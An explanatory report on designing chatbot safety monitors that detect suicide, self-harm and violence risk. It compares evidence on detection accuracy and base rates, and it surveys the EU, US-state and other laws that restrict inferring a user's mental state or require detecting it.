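# Designing safety monitors when a user's internal state may not be inferred or cannot be inferred reliably

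## What a safety monitor does and what it cannot see

A safety monitor is a system that reads activity on an AI service and decides whether it calls for more than the normal reply. Companies that run chatbots use monitors mainly to detect users who may be close to harming themselves or may be planning to harm someone else. An alert can lead to anything from a helpline number on the screen to a call to the police. Monitors are difficult to design because the service has only text and some traces of account activity, and never observes the person's state of mind, which would be the most useful fact.

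Suppose a user types, "I wonder about death lately, but not how or when it would happen." The service can answer as it would any remark about mortality, add a helpline to its answer, or pass the conversation to a member of staff, who may decide to contact somebody. Hanson's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that when testers gave this sentence to a chatbot, it replied as if to a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

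Hanson counts that as a failure, and in the test it was one, because the sentence represented passive suicidal ideation (a wish to be dead, as opposed to active thoughts of killing oneself). Outside the test, the same sentence could come from someone in danger or from a student writing an essay on Epicurus.

### The parts of a monitor

Most safety monitors have the same basic parts in the same order: an input, a trigger, a second check, a response and a record. One of the better documented examples is the monitor in Ash, a chatbot that Slingshot AI built for mental-health support. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes and audits this monitor; four of the paper's six authors work at Slingshot.

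Ash's monitor receives the user's messages but not the chatbot's replies. A designer has to choose both the source and how much material to judge at once. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, lists options ranging from a single message to a whole conversation, several conversations, the account, and signals from outside the service. A wider input can show a pattern that no single message shows, but it requires collecting and keeping more information about the person.

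The trigger is the condition that makes the monitor act. In Ash, the trigger is a model that converts each message into numbers representing its meaning and flags messages that may concern suicide or self-harm. Slingshot tuned it to miss as few of these as possible, so it also flags harmless messages. A tripwire is a simpler trigger that fires on a fixed, observable event, such as a phrase or a type of request, without estimating anything about the person. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which deals mainly with violence, lists both kinds of tools, with classifiers and reasoning models used alongside blocklists and hash-matching. Hash-matching compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files.

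Because a trigger of this kind is often wrong, many monitors have a second check. Ash passes the messages it flags to a slower language model that filters out false alarms. OpenAI uses trained people for this check when the concern is possible violence, saying that automated systems may pick up a signal "without fully capturing intent or nuance".

The system then responds, and any step beyond its normal reply is an escalation. These steps vary widely in severity. Ash shows a banner with crisis resources and monitors the chatbot's replies more closely for up to five turns. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* describes a banner that stays hidden for about two hours after the user dismisses it. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a stronger step. An adult user nominates a friend or relative in advance. If the automated system detects seriously worrying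 talk of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that the contact may be notified, a small team reviews the case, and the contact may then receive a short message with no transcript. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations point to an imminent and credible risk of harm to other people.

The last part, the record, gets too little attention. It should include which trigger fired, the result of the second check and what the user saw; otherwise nobody can count the wrong alerts afterwards. According to Hanson, most of the US state laws on detecting suicidal ideation in chatbot conversations also require operators to report how often they refer users to help. But the record also amounts to a list of people whom a company's software has linked with suicide, which makes it extremely sensitive.

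A monitor can watch the user's words, the user's behaviour or the model's output. Ash's monitor watches the user's words. OpenAI's reviewers also look at patterns of behaviour over time, such as repeated attempts at misuse. Saltz and Leibowicz note that Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, lets developers block replies that would enable or encourage self-harm. A monitor can check whether a reply contains dangerous instructions without inferring anything about the person who asked. The check can still be wrong. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that some content got through because the classifier underestimated its severity.

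The monitor is also separate from the chatbot's handling of the conversation, so either can respond to a risk the other misses. In a sample of 20,000 Ash conversations, Stamatis and colleagues found 80 in which the monitor's classifier had missed talk of suicide or self-injury that clinicians confirmed. The chatbot had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them.

### Three questions about one sentence

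It is easy to confuse three questions: what the user said, what the user is going through, and what the user will do. A trigger that answers one can seem to answer all three, but each question has a different answer for the sentence about death.

The expressed content is what the user said. Here, the user reports having wondered about death recently and mentions no method or time. Two readers can settle any disagreement about that description by checking it against the user's words.

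The sentence does not establish the user's internal state, meaning what they feel, intend or suffer from. It could reflect passive ideation, grief, or idle curiosity after a funeral. A clinician would ask more questions and might still be unsure.

Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026), in *Beyond the Flag*, had a psychiatrist grade 516 posts from an online suicide forum on a four-level scale. The second level, "Ideation", includes vague thoughts of death without a plan or timeline, so the sentence would probably get that grade. But the grade is a judgement about the writer's risk. Krishnan and colleagues write that grading how harmful a text is and grading its writer's risk are "not interchangeable constructs", even though researchers call both "suicide content detection".

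European regulators draw a similar line in draft guidelines on the EU's AI Act. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), software that counts a newsreader's smiles is doing emotion recognition only if it also concludes from them that the newsreader is happy.

Hospital records may not reliably show a patient's true internal state, even when they are labelled for training software to recognise it. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) examines ScAN, a collection of 12,759 clinical notes in which an annotator had marked passages about suicidal thoughts and attempts. Of 897 passages labelled as present suicidal ideation, 27.8% contained markers of past history, so some of them may describe an earlier episode. A companion detection system also merges cases in which the annotator was unsure of suicidal intent with cases labelled negative. Software trained on such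 labels learns to reproduce what clinicians wrote down and how an annotator read it, which may be useful but can differ from what the patient was thinking or feeling.

A user's words are least useful for predicting what the user will do. The best predictor of suicide is past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, and Saltz and Leibowicz point out that most AI systems have no access to that history. People also move towards crisis and back, sometimes within one conversation. Even a correct reading of someone's state doesn't reliably predict what they will do. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

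Companies' descriptions of their triggers mix content, the user's state and predictions about what the user will do. Anthropic's protocol for suicide and self-harm stays fairly close to content. Its detector looks for expressions of distress, but it also fires when a user wants to help somebody else or is writing fiction with suicide as a central theme, so an alert doesn't establish the user's own state. OpenAI's description of Trusted Contact starts with what the user has discussed but extends to what the user may be experiencing, and OpenAI concedes that a notice "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing". For violence, OpenAI asks its reviewers whether the activity breaks its policies and whether the user may carry out an act of violence. The first question is largely about content and the second requires a prediction, so a reviewer could be confident about one while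 having very little evidence for the other.

The line between content and state is not perfectly sharp. It takes some interpretation to read "I wonder about death lately" as a remark about oneself rather than a lyric or a quotation. A second reader can check that interpretation against the text and the messages around it, but nobody at the service can check a claim about the user's state that way.

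### Counting right and wrong alerts

The same few measures describe how well a trigger works, whichever question it is meant to answer. *TRIAGE* (Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to evaluating medical AI, uses an example of 1,000 people who take a screening test for a heart disorder. The counts in that example apply equally well to a monitor.

| | Condition present | Condition absent | Total |
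|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger fires | 160 | 100 | 260 |
| Trigger stays silent | 40 | 700 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of people who have the condition, which is 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition for whom the trigger fires, which is 160 out of 200, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition for whom it does not fire, which is 700 out of 800, or 87.5%. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the condition for whom it does fire, which is 100 out of 800, or 12.5%.

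All of these start from people whose condition is already known. A staff member who receives an alert does not know the person's condition and wants to know how likely the alert is to be right. That probability is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that are true cases. Here it is 160 out of 260, or 61.5%.

The likelihood ratio connects the two views. It is the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 80% / 12.5% = 6.4, and a positive result multiplies the odds by that amount. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh et al., 2009) takes doctors through the steps. The odds before the test are 200 to 800, or 0.25, and a positive result raises them to 0.25 × 6.4 = 1.6. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, 1.6 / 2.6 = 61.5%, which is the same PPV as before.

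If only 10 of the 1,000 people have the condition, the same trigger catches 8 of them and also fires on 12.5% of the other 990, or about 124 people. Only 8 of the roughly 132 alerts are right, so the PPV drops from 61.5% to 6%. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) gives the general rule that a test's sensitivity and specificity stay more or less stable, while its predictive values change with the base rate. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It compares detecting these conversations to testing for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

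A trigger can still be useful when the base rate is low. Stamatis and colleagues had clinicians read 600 randomly selected Ash conversations without knowing the software's conclusions. Six contained suicidal or self-harm content, a base rate of 1%. The language model that served as judge in the audit flagged all six and five others, so its PPV was 54.5%, about nine times the figure in the example above. The gain comes from specificity, since the model flagged only five of the 594 conversations without such content. That is a false-positive rate of 0.8%, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 119. With only six cases, however, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 54% to 100%.

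The 54.5% PPV is based on clinicians' judgments of what each conversation contained. They counted a conversation as a true case if someone wrote about suicide or self-harm, whether or not the writer was in danger that day. If they had been able to establish each user's actual state, or to follow the users for a year, the PPV for the same eleven alerts could have been quite different. Any published accuracy figure applies only to the question its reference labels answer, whether that question is about the content of a conversation, the user's current state, or what happens to the user later.

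### When the person's state is off limits

A designer may be unable to use inferences about a user's internal state or future conduct because a rule forbids or restricts them or because they are wrong too often. The EU's AI Act prohibits emotion recognition in workplaces and education institutions, as FPF's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains, though the ban does not cover inferences from typed text. According to Hanson, Washington State's health-privacy law treats a conclusion about someone's mental state as protected health data. On accuracy, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. They found positive predictive values of 6% to 17%, and more than half of the people who later harmed themselves or died by suicide had been classed as low risk.

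An inference about a user's internal state must be both permitted and accurate before a designer acts on it. Many designers will be unable to meet either condition. They can still use what the user wrote, what the account did, what the model is about to reply, and whatever the user has chosen to tell the service or agreed to beforehand. How much protection can a monitor give using only this information?

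## What the law forbids, restricts and requires

A designer of safety monitors has to consult separate rules on biometric systems, therapy, health data, employment and companion chatbots, because no single law governs these monitors. The rules differ in whom they bind, what data they cover, which conclusions they restrict and what exceptions they allow. Some forbid an inference that others come close to requiring.

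To make the rules easier to compare, this section applies them to an invented chatbot with a million weekly users in the United States and Europe. Users can type or speak to it. Most use it at home, but the company also sells it to employers and schools. The company wants to run one monitor for all users.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act bans emotion recognition systems in workplaces and education institutions. The ban covers selling such a system as well as using one, has exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the ban. They are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation, but regulators will probably start from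 them.

The Commission limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data that technical processing extracts from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as face, voice, gait, heartbeat or typing rhythm. The ban therefore covers software that infers an employee's emotions from how they type, but not from what they write. As far as Article 5(1)(f) is concerned, the invented service may check a pupil's message for signs of despair, but it may not use the pauses between keystrokes as a further clue. If the pupil speaks instead, the service may not infer emotion from tone or pitch. A transcript seems closer to written text, though the Commission gives no example of one.

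Under the Commission's guidelines, counting a newsreader's smiles is not emotion recognition, but concluding that the newsreader is happy is. The same distinction applies to frowns and raised voices. Calling the conclusion an "attitude" doesn't change this, because the Commission treats an angry attitude as an emotion. A system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is "furious and about to become violent" therefore counts as emotion recognition. Pain and fatigue count as physical states rather than emotions, so an employer may use a system that warns a driver who is getting tired.

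Whether the ban covers suicidal intent is less clear. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system covers emotions and intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. FPF concludes that intentions seem to fall outside the ban, but also lists suicidal intentions among those the ban could cover at work or in education. The Dutch data protection authority reads the ban as covering both emotions and intentions. A designer who relied on the ban's omission of intentions would have to argue that the system detects suicidal intent without detecting distress, which would be hard to show.

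The Commission reads both settings broadly. A workplace is any physical or virtual space where people work, and the ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes online courses, vocational training and admissions. A language app may use emotion recognition on somebody who chose the app privately, but not on students whose college requires them to use it. To know whether the ban applies, the invented company therefore needs to know who requires people to use its product, as well as what the product does.

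The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly, although safety reasons include the protection of life and health and it lists suicide prevention among the medical uses of emotion recognition. Therapeutic use means a CE-marked medical device, one whose maker has declared that it meets EU requirements. Systems for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education remain prohibited, as does general monitoring of stress. Any use that qualifies must be strictly necessary, limited in time and scale, and subject to safeguards such as a written expert opinion obtained beforehand. The assessment must also cover whether less intrusive means would achieve the same purpose. A school's plan to analyse pupils' voices for suicide risk would probably fail this test if a text trigger would work instead.

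FPF identifies two further gaps. It is unclear whether the ban covers a product that infers emotion only as a secondary function, such as meeting software that transcribes speech and also infers mood. The definition of biometric data is also open to dispute. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, counts data as biometric only if they can identify a particular person. The Commission uses a wider definition for the AI Act, although a recital in the Act ties the term to the GDPR. If a court adopted the narrower definition, many voice monitors would fall outside the ban.

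They would still have to comply with data protection law. In the 2022 Budapest Bank case, Hungary's data protection authority did not classify the bank's voice data as biometric, but still found that the bank's emotion analysis breached the GDPR and ordered the bank to stop analysing emotions in its voice recordings.

Outside work and education, the AI Act generally permits emotion recognition from biometric data but classes it as high-risk, which puts extra duties on the provider and the company using it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), AI companions that work through language are not specifically high-risk, but one meant to read emotions from voice or video calls may be. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems*, a briefing by the law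 firm Arthur Cox, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, but left the emotion ban unchanged. The amendment added two prohibitions, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material. These have applied since 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026). The amendment also added Article 4a, which allows companies to process health data and other sensitive data to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not work, and they must delete the data afterwards. The invented company could use this provision to test whether its monitor misses more cases in some groups of users than in others, but not to justify running the monitor.

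A monitor for violence raises a separate issue under Article 5(1)(d), which prohibits systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. It allows systems that support a human assessment of objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. An explicit threat that a user typed is much closer to such a fact than a score based on the user's age, mood and habits. How far the prohibition applies to a private company's safety team will depend on the case.

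### The Illinois rule on mental states

Illinois has the most broadly worded prohibition covered here. Its *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which became law in August 2025, bars licensed professionals from allowing AI to "detect emotions or mental states". The prohibition is not limited to biometric data, has no exception for emergencies, and applies even if the patient consents. Read on its own, the quoted phrase would rule out almost any suicide monitor, including one that analyzes only text.

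It binds relatively few people, however. The licensed professionals are psychologists, social workers, counsellors, marriage and family therapists and several smaller groups. The definition leaves out physicians, so the prohibition does not appear to bind a psychiatrist. (The same definition determines who may offer therapy at all, so on a literal reading psychiatrists could not offer it, which the legislature can hardly have intended.)

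A different part of the act bars every person and company from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. A company that markets a chatbot as a therapist breaks this rule whatever its monitor detects, and faces a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. A chatbot doesn't qualify as peer support, which the act defines as help from individuals with lived experience.

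The invented service falls outside the act as long as it doesn't offer therapy. The company has to be careful how it advertises the service, because the act counts any service provided to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental health as therapy.

The act permits a clinic to use a chatbot for appointments, but it is hard to apply when a patient tells the chatbot that she wants to die. A tripwire that forwards her message to the therapist without comment arguably detects only words, whereas a model that rates her risk detects a mental state. Because the act defines neither "detect" nor "mental states", even the tripwire carries some legal risk.

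### Conclusions that count as health data

The GDPR covers text as well as voice. Article 9 prohibits processing some sensitive kinds of personal data, including data concerning health, unless an exception applies. Health includes mental health, so a note that a user has depression is clearly health data. It is less clear whether Article 9 also covers a conclusion about health that a company draws from non-medical material.

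In case C-184/20, decided in 2022, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing data that indirectly reveal sensitive information, through comparison or deduction, counts as processing sensitive data. Lithuanian law required people in certain public positions to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published declarations online with the name of the person's spouse or partner. Readers can often deduce sexual orientation from that name. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court added that the revealed information need not be correct. If a monitor wrongly marks a novelist as a suicide risk because of a scene she is writing, the label may still be health data.

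The exceptions in Article 9 suit a safety monitor poorly. A company may process health data with the user's explicit consent, which takes more than accepting general terms. It may also do so to protect somebody's vital interests, but only if the user is physically or legally incapable of consenting, and an adult typing to a chatbot is usually capable. The exception for substantial public interest requires a basis in EU or national law. That leaves explicit consent as the main route for most services.

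Washington State's My Health My Data Act protects conclusions about a consumer's mental health, including those a company reaches through machine learning. A company needs consent to collect such information unless the collection is necessary to provide a product or service the consumer requested. Sharing it requires separate consent. The act doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, so it would cover the invented service's users at home but not the employees of its business customers.

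For those employees, the main federal limit is the Americans with Disabilities Act, which applies to employers with 15 or more staff. An employer may not require a medical examination, or ask whether an employee has a disability, unless the examination or question is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these rules, treats a psychological test designed to identify a mental disorder as a medical examination. It accepts an inquiry when the employer reasonably believes, on objective evidence, that a medical condition will make an employee a direct threat.

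Routine screening of staff conversations for signs of mental illness would be hard to justify under that standard, although an explicit threat could supply the objective evidence. The duty falls on the employer, not the chatbot's maker, so the sales contract needs to settle who receives an alert. The legal risk is much lower if the employee sees a helpline number and the employer learns nothing.

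### Laws that require detection

These laws limit what a company may conclude about its users, but at least five US states require operators of companion chatbots to look for signs of suicide or self-harm. The statutes are California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), New York's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) and Connecticut's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026), which began as Senate Bill 5. Differences in their wording affect the design of a monitor.

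| State | Wording of the duty | Enforcement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Referral "if the user expresses suicidal ideation, suicide, or self-harm"; "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York | "reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation or expressions of self-harm" | Attorney general | Already in force |
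| Washington | "reasonable methods for identifying expressions of suicidal ideation or self-harm, including eating disorders" | Lawsuits under the state's consumer protection act | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon | "evidence-based methods for detecting input" that consists of suicidal or self-harm "ideation or intent" | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | 1 January 2027 |
| Connecticut | "evidence-based methods" to detect expressions "clearly indicating a risk of suicide, self-harm or imminent physical violence" | Attorney general only | 1 January 2027 |

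California, Oregon and Connecticut use an "evidence-based" standard, while New York and Washington use "reasonable". Some secondary sources differ from Connecticut's enacted text, which requires "evidence-based methods". PPC Land's *Connecticut's AI bill targets companion bots, hiring tools and frontier models* describes a duty to make "reasonable efforts", as does an official bill analysis from the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), which covered an earlier version of the bill.

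None of the three "evidence-based" statutes defines the term. It implies that an operator should be able to produce evidence that its method works, so an untested list of phrases would be a weak way to comply. A "reasonable" standard may be easier to meet. In *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*, a chart for the Future of Privacy Forum, Gluck (2026) expects Washington's standard to allow more variation between operators. According to Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws*, New York's law explains neither what counts as an "expression" nor what is reasonable, beyond referring users to crisis services.

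It is also unclear whether California's phrase sets a standard for the whole monitor or only for the figures in the annual report. The phrase appears in the section on annual reports and uses the verb "measuring", whereas the duty to refer a user to help depends on what the user "expresses". Gluck groups it with the safety protocol. A cautious operator would do the same, because a private plaintiff could argue for the wider reading.

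Gluck suggests that Oregon's reference to "intent" may require operators to assess signals of potential action as well as expressions of distress. The text gives this broad reading only limited support, because the operator must detect input that "consists of" ideation or intent. That wording covers a message in which a user says she intends to kill herself tonight, but not the fact that a user logs in at unusual hours. Washington's reference to eating disorders may be harder to apply, because much ordinary talk about food and dieting resembles the talk that the legislature had in mind.

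Connecticut is the only one of the five to include violence. Its threshold is higher than the others', because the expression must "clearly" indicate a risk and the violence must be imminent. An ambiguous remark does not seem to trigger the duty, so Connecticut operators can use narrower triggers.

Whether a chatbot legally counts as a companion depends on the state. California and Washington define a companion chatbot mainly by whether it gives human-like responses and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. Gluck notes that this definition may cover tutors and general assistants. Oregon also requires the system to remember earlier sessions, ask unprompted questions about emotional topics and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. The invented service would probably be a companion in California and Washington, but in Oregon its status could depend on whether it asks users,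 unprompted, how they are feeling.

Washington and Connecticut define a "user" as someone who uses the companion for personal purposes. The detection duty in those states therefore probably does not cover an employee who uses the invented service for work, but the employer is still subject to the limits on medical inquiries.

All five laws require the operator to refer the user to crisis services, but none requires it to tell the police or the user's family. Oregon and Connecticut require a further step if the user continues to express suicidal thoughts after the first referral. In Oregon, the operator must use clinical best practices to decide what additional intervention the companion provides, but the act doesn't describe the intervention. Washington also requires operators to take reasonable measures against chatbot replies that encourage self-harm or describe how to do it. An operator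 can meet this requirement without drawing any conclusion about the user.

More states are adopting rules for chatbots that can sustain relationships with users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* also lists Nebraska, Idaho, Iowa and Georgia among the states that have them.

China's rules on human-like AI services have been in force since 15 July 2026. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China published in December 2025 went further than any of the US laws. It would have required providers to identify users' states and assess their emotions and their dependence on the service. If a user explicitly raised suicide or self-harm, a person would have had to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact. A company entering the Chinese market has to check each of these duties against the final text.

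### Whether detecting an expression differs from inferring a state

A company can try to satisfy both groups of laws by claiming that its monitor only detects what users express. How well this works depends on the law.

The AI Act's treatment of text gives only weak support to the distinction between detecting an expression and inferring an emotion. The Commission's example of a permitted text system does infer emotions, and it falls outside the ban only because written text is not biometric data. The Commission's example of the smile is more useful because it applies the distinction to biometric data, and a system may detect a smile as long as nobody uses it to infer an emotion. By analogy, a monitor that records "the message contains a statement about wanting to die" has detected an expression. If the company then uses that record to rank users by how suicidal they are, it has made an inference,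 whatever it calls the record.

The state laws on detection mostly support the distinction between what a user expresses and the user's internal state. Washington and Connecticut refer to expressions, and Oregon refers to input. New York's phrase "detecting and addressing suicidal ideation" sounds more like a state of mind, but the ideation must be "expressed by a user". California's requirement to measure suicidal ideation fits least well, but an operator could reasonably measure how often users express it, since the law requires a count of referrals and not a diagnosis.

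Avoiding inference helps much less under health-privacy law. A user who writes "I've been suicidal since my diagnosis" has disclosed health information herself, and a monitor that processes the message handles that information without inferring anything. A neutral category can also reveal a state indirectly, as the partner's name did in C-184/20. The Court has not set a precise limit on this reasoning, and one objection is that somebody could deduce something about health from almost any message. But a trigger built specifically to find talk of suicide probably falls well within that limit, because the company chose the category for what it suggests about the user.

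Under these laws, the form of the record matters more than the name of the category. Suppose the invented service's monitor fires on the remark "I wonder about death lately", and the service shows a helpline number. The company could write "suicide risk: moderate" on the user's profile, which is very likely health data. It could instead record under the account number that rule 12 fired and the helpline appeared. That is more accurate, but anyone who knows what rule 12 looks for can infer the same risk. The company could also add one to a weekly total and keep nothing that can be linked to the user. Such a total is not personal data, but reading and classifying the message is still processing under the GDPR, even if the company discards the result a second later.

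### Meeting a detection duty under privacy law

The sharpest conflict is in Washington State, where from January 2027 an operator may not offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for detecting suicidal ideation. The state's health-data act protects much of the data such a protocol produces, and the chatbot law doesn't mention that act. The best argument for reconciling them is that detection is necessary to provide the service the user requested, because the operator can't lawfully provide it otherwise. That argument covers detecting expressions of suicidal ideation and showing a referral, but it doesn't obviously cover keeping a profile of the user's mental health, using the result to train other products or sending it to a third party.

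California, Oregon and Washington all require reports of referral numbers. California and Oregon also prohibit these reports from including personal information that identifies anyone. A running total is enough to meet the reporting duty, so the duty creates less of a conflict than it might appear to.

A service has to keep some information to meet some of the laws' requirements. Oregon and Connecticut call for a different response if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, so the service has to remember that it made one. A flag that expires at the end of the conversation would use less data than a permanent mark on the account, but it would miss a user who returns the next day. The "evidence-based" standard is another reason to keep data, because a company needs some conversations whose correct classification it knows to show that its method works. A small test set, collected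 with consent and stored apart from user accounts, would be easier to defend than a permanent archive of every alert.

A US duty to detect doesn't make detection lawful in Europe. The public-interest exception in Article 9 requires a basis in EU or member-state law, which an Oregon statute doesn't provide. If the invented company ran its Oregon monitor on European users, it would need another exception, probably explicit consent. Some users would refuse, but the company could still control what the chatbot says to them and show a helpline link to everyone, since neither measure requires inferring anything about the individual.

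This table gives the legal position as of December 2026. "Allowed" means the law named in the row does not prohibit the practice, but other laws may still restrict it.

| Setting | Data | What the designer may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| EU workplace or education | Voice, face, gestures, typing rhythm | Prohibited to infer emotions, with narrow medical and safety exceptions |
| EU workplace or education | Written text | Allowed under the AI Act's emotion ban; the GDPR's limits on health data apply |
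| EU, private use | Voice, face, gestures, typing rhythm | Generally allowed under the AI Act; high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, and the GDPR applies now |
| EU, private use | Written text | Not specifically high-risk under the AI Act; explicit consent is the main route if the monitor processes health data |
| Illinois, therapy by a licensed professional | Any | Prohibited to let AI detect emotions or mental states |
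| Illinois, service that does not offer therapy | Any | Outside the Illinois act |
| US workplace | Anything that amounts to a medical examination or disability inquiry | Allowed only if job-related and consistent with business necessity |
| Washington, private use | Health information, including inferred information | Collection requires consent or must be necessary for the requested service; sharing requires separate consent |
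| Companion chatbots in California and New York | What the user expresses | Must detect suicidal ideation or self-harm and refer the user to crisis services |
| Companion chatbots in Washington, from 2027 | What the user expresses | Must also cover eating disorders and limit harmful replies |
| Companion chatbots in Oregon, from 2027 | What the user types or says | Must also provide further intervention if the user continues |
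| Companion chatbots in Connecticut, from 2027 | Expressions that clearly indicate a risk | Must also cover imminent physical violence and make a further referral if the user continues |

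## Testing whether an inference is accurate enough to use

A company that may lawfully infer a user's state still has to find out whether the inference is accurate enough to use. Suppose a vendor offers the invented service a model that scores each user's risk of suicide, with an advertised accuracy of 0.93. That figure could be correct even if the model is wrong about most of the people it flags. The best evidence on how this happens comes from health care, where researchers have spent decades trying to predict suicide and self-harm from diagnoses, prescriptions, admissions and earlier attempts. A chatbot company normally knows far less about its users.

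### Fifty-three studies of machine learning

Spittal and colleagues' 2025 review covers 53 studies that used machine learning to predict suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. They included only studies that reported enough data to reconstruct the counts of right and wrong predictions. Together, the studies cover 35 million records and 249,000 cases. When a study gave several cut-offs, the reviewers used the one that flagged the top 5% of scores.

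Thirty-six of the studies used a cohort design, in which researchers take a whole group of people and check who came to harm. The other 17 used a case-control design, in which researchers start with people who came to harm and add a chosen number who did not. The reviewers pooled the two designs separately wherever they had at least five estimates. Their summary includes the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the usual measure of how well a model ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who came to harm gets a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

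| Outcome and design | Estimates | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 12 | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 20 | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 13 | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 7 | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

A likelihood ratio between 6.5 and 9.9 is informative but falls just short of 10, which the reviewers treat as the minimum for a clinically meaningful test. The yearly base rate in the cohort studies was only 0.7% for suicide and 2.1% for self-harm. Even after multiplying those odds by nine or ten, about five in six self-harm alerts and sixteen in seventeen suicide alerts would be false.

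A low-risk result is not very reassuring either. The negative likelihood ratio, which says how much a negative result shrinks the odds, was 0.6 in the cohort studies. For self-harm that lowers the chance from 2.1% to about 1.3%. (The review's own negative predictive values for self-harm, 90% and 96%, do not fit its base rate, since 97.9% of people would not harm themselves even if nobody tested them.)

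Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias, with 26 at high risk and 24 unclear. The likelihood ratio for suicide has a wide range, from 3.8 to 21.9, so a particular model could be much better or worse than the average.

Spittal and colleagues then calculated how a hypothetical model would perform in groups with different base rates. Part of their table follows. The pooled likelihood ratios in their review lie roughly between the first two columns of results.

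| Outcome over one year | Base rate | PPV at ratio 6 | PPV at ratio 10 | PPV at ratio 20 | PPV at ratio 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, general population | 0.01% | 0.06% | 0.10% | 0.20% | 0.50% |
| Suicide after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 2.9% | 4.8% | 9.1% | 20.1% |
| Self-harm, general population | 1.5% | 8.4% | 13.2% | 23.3% | 43.2% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2.0% | 10.9% | 16.9% | 29.0% | 50.5% |
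| Self-harm after leaving a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 29.4% | 41.0% | 58.2% | 77.7% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 53.3% | 65.6% | 79.2% | 90.5% |

The users of a general chatbot probably resemble the general population more than they resemble patients leaving a psychiatric ward. If so, a model that matched the best pooled result would correctly predict suicide in roughly one alert out of a thousand, even counting suicides up to a year after the alert.

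The reviewers doubt that anybody can reach the much better values in the lower right corner of the table. One reason is that services want to know about the next few days or weeks, and shorter periods have lower base rates. After discharge from a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of people harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks, which cuts the PPV at a likelihood ratio of 20 from 58% to 30%. The other reason is that a very high likelihood ratio usually requires a very strict cut-off. In one of the 53 studies, Zheng and colleagues reached a ratio of 62 among general hospital patients, but their model identified only 6.9% of those who harmed themselves, and nine in ten of its alerts were still wrong.

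### How a weak model can look strong

The case-control studies found an AUROC of 0.93 and a sensitivity of 82%, compared with 0.80 and 46% in cohort studies of the same outcome. A vendor would naturally quote the case-control figures, but there are reasons to distrust them.

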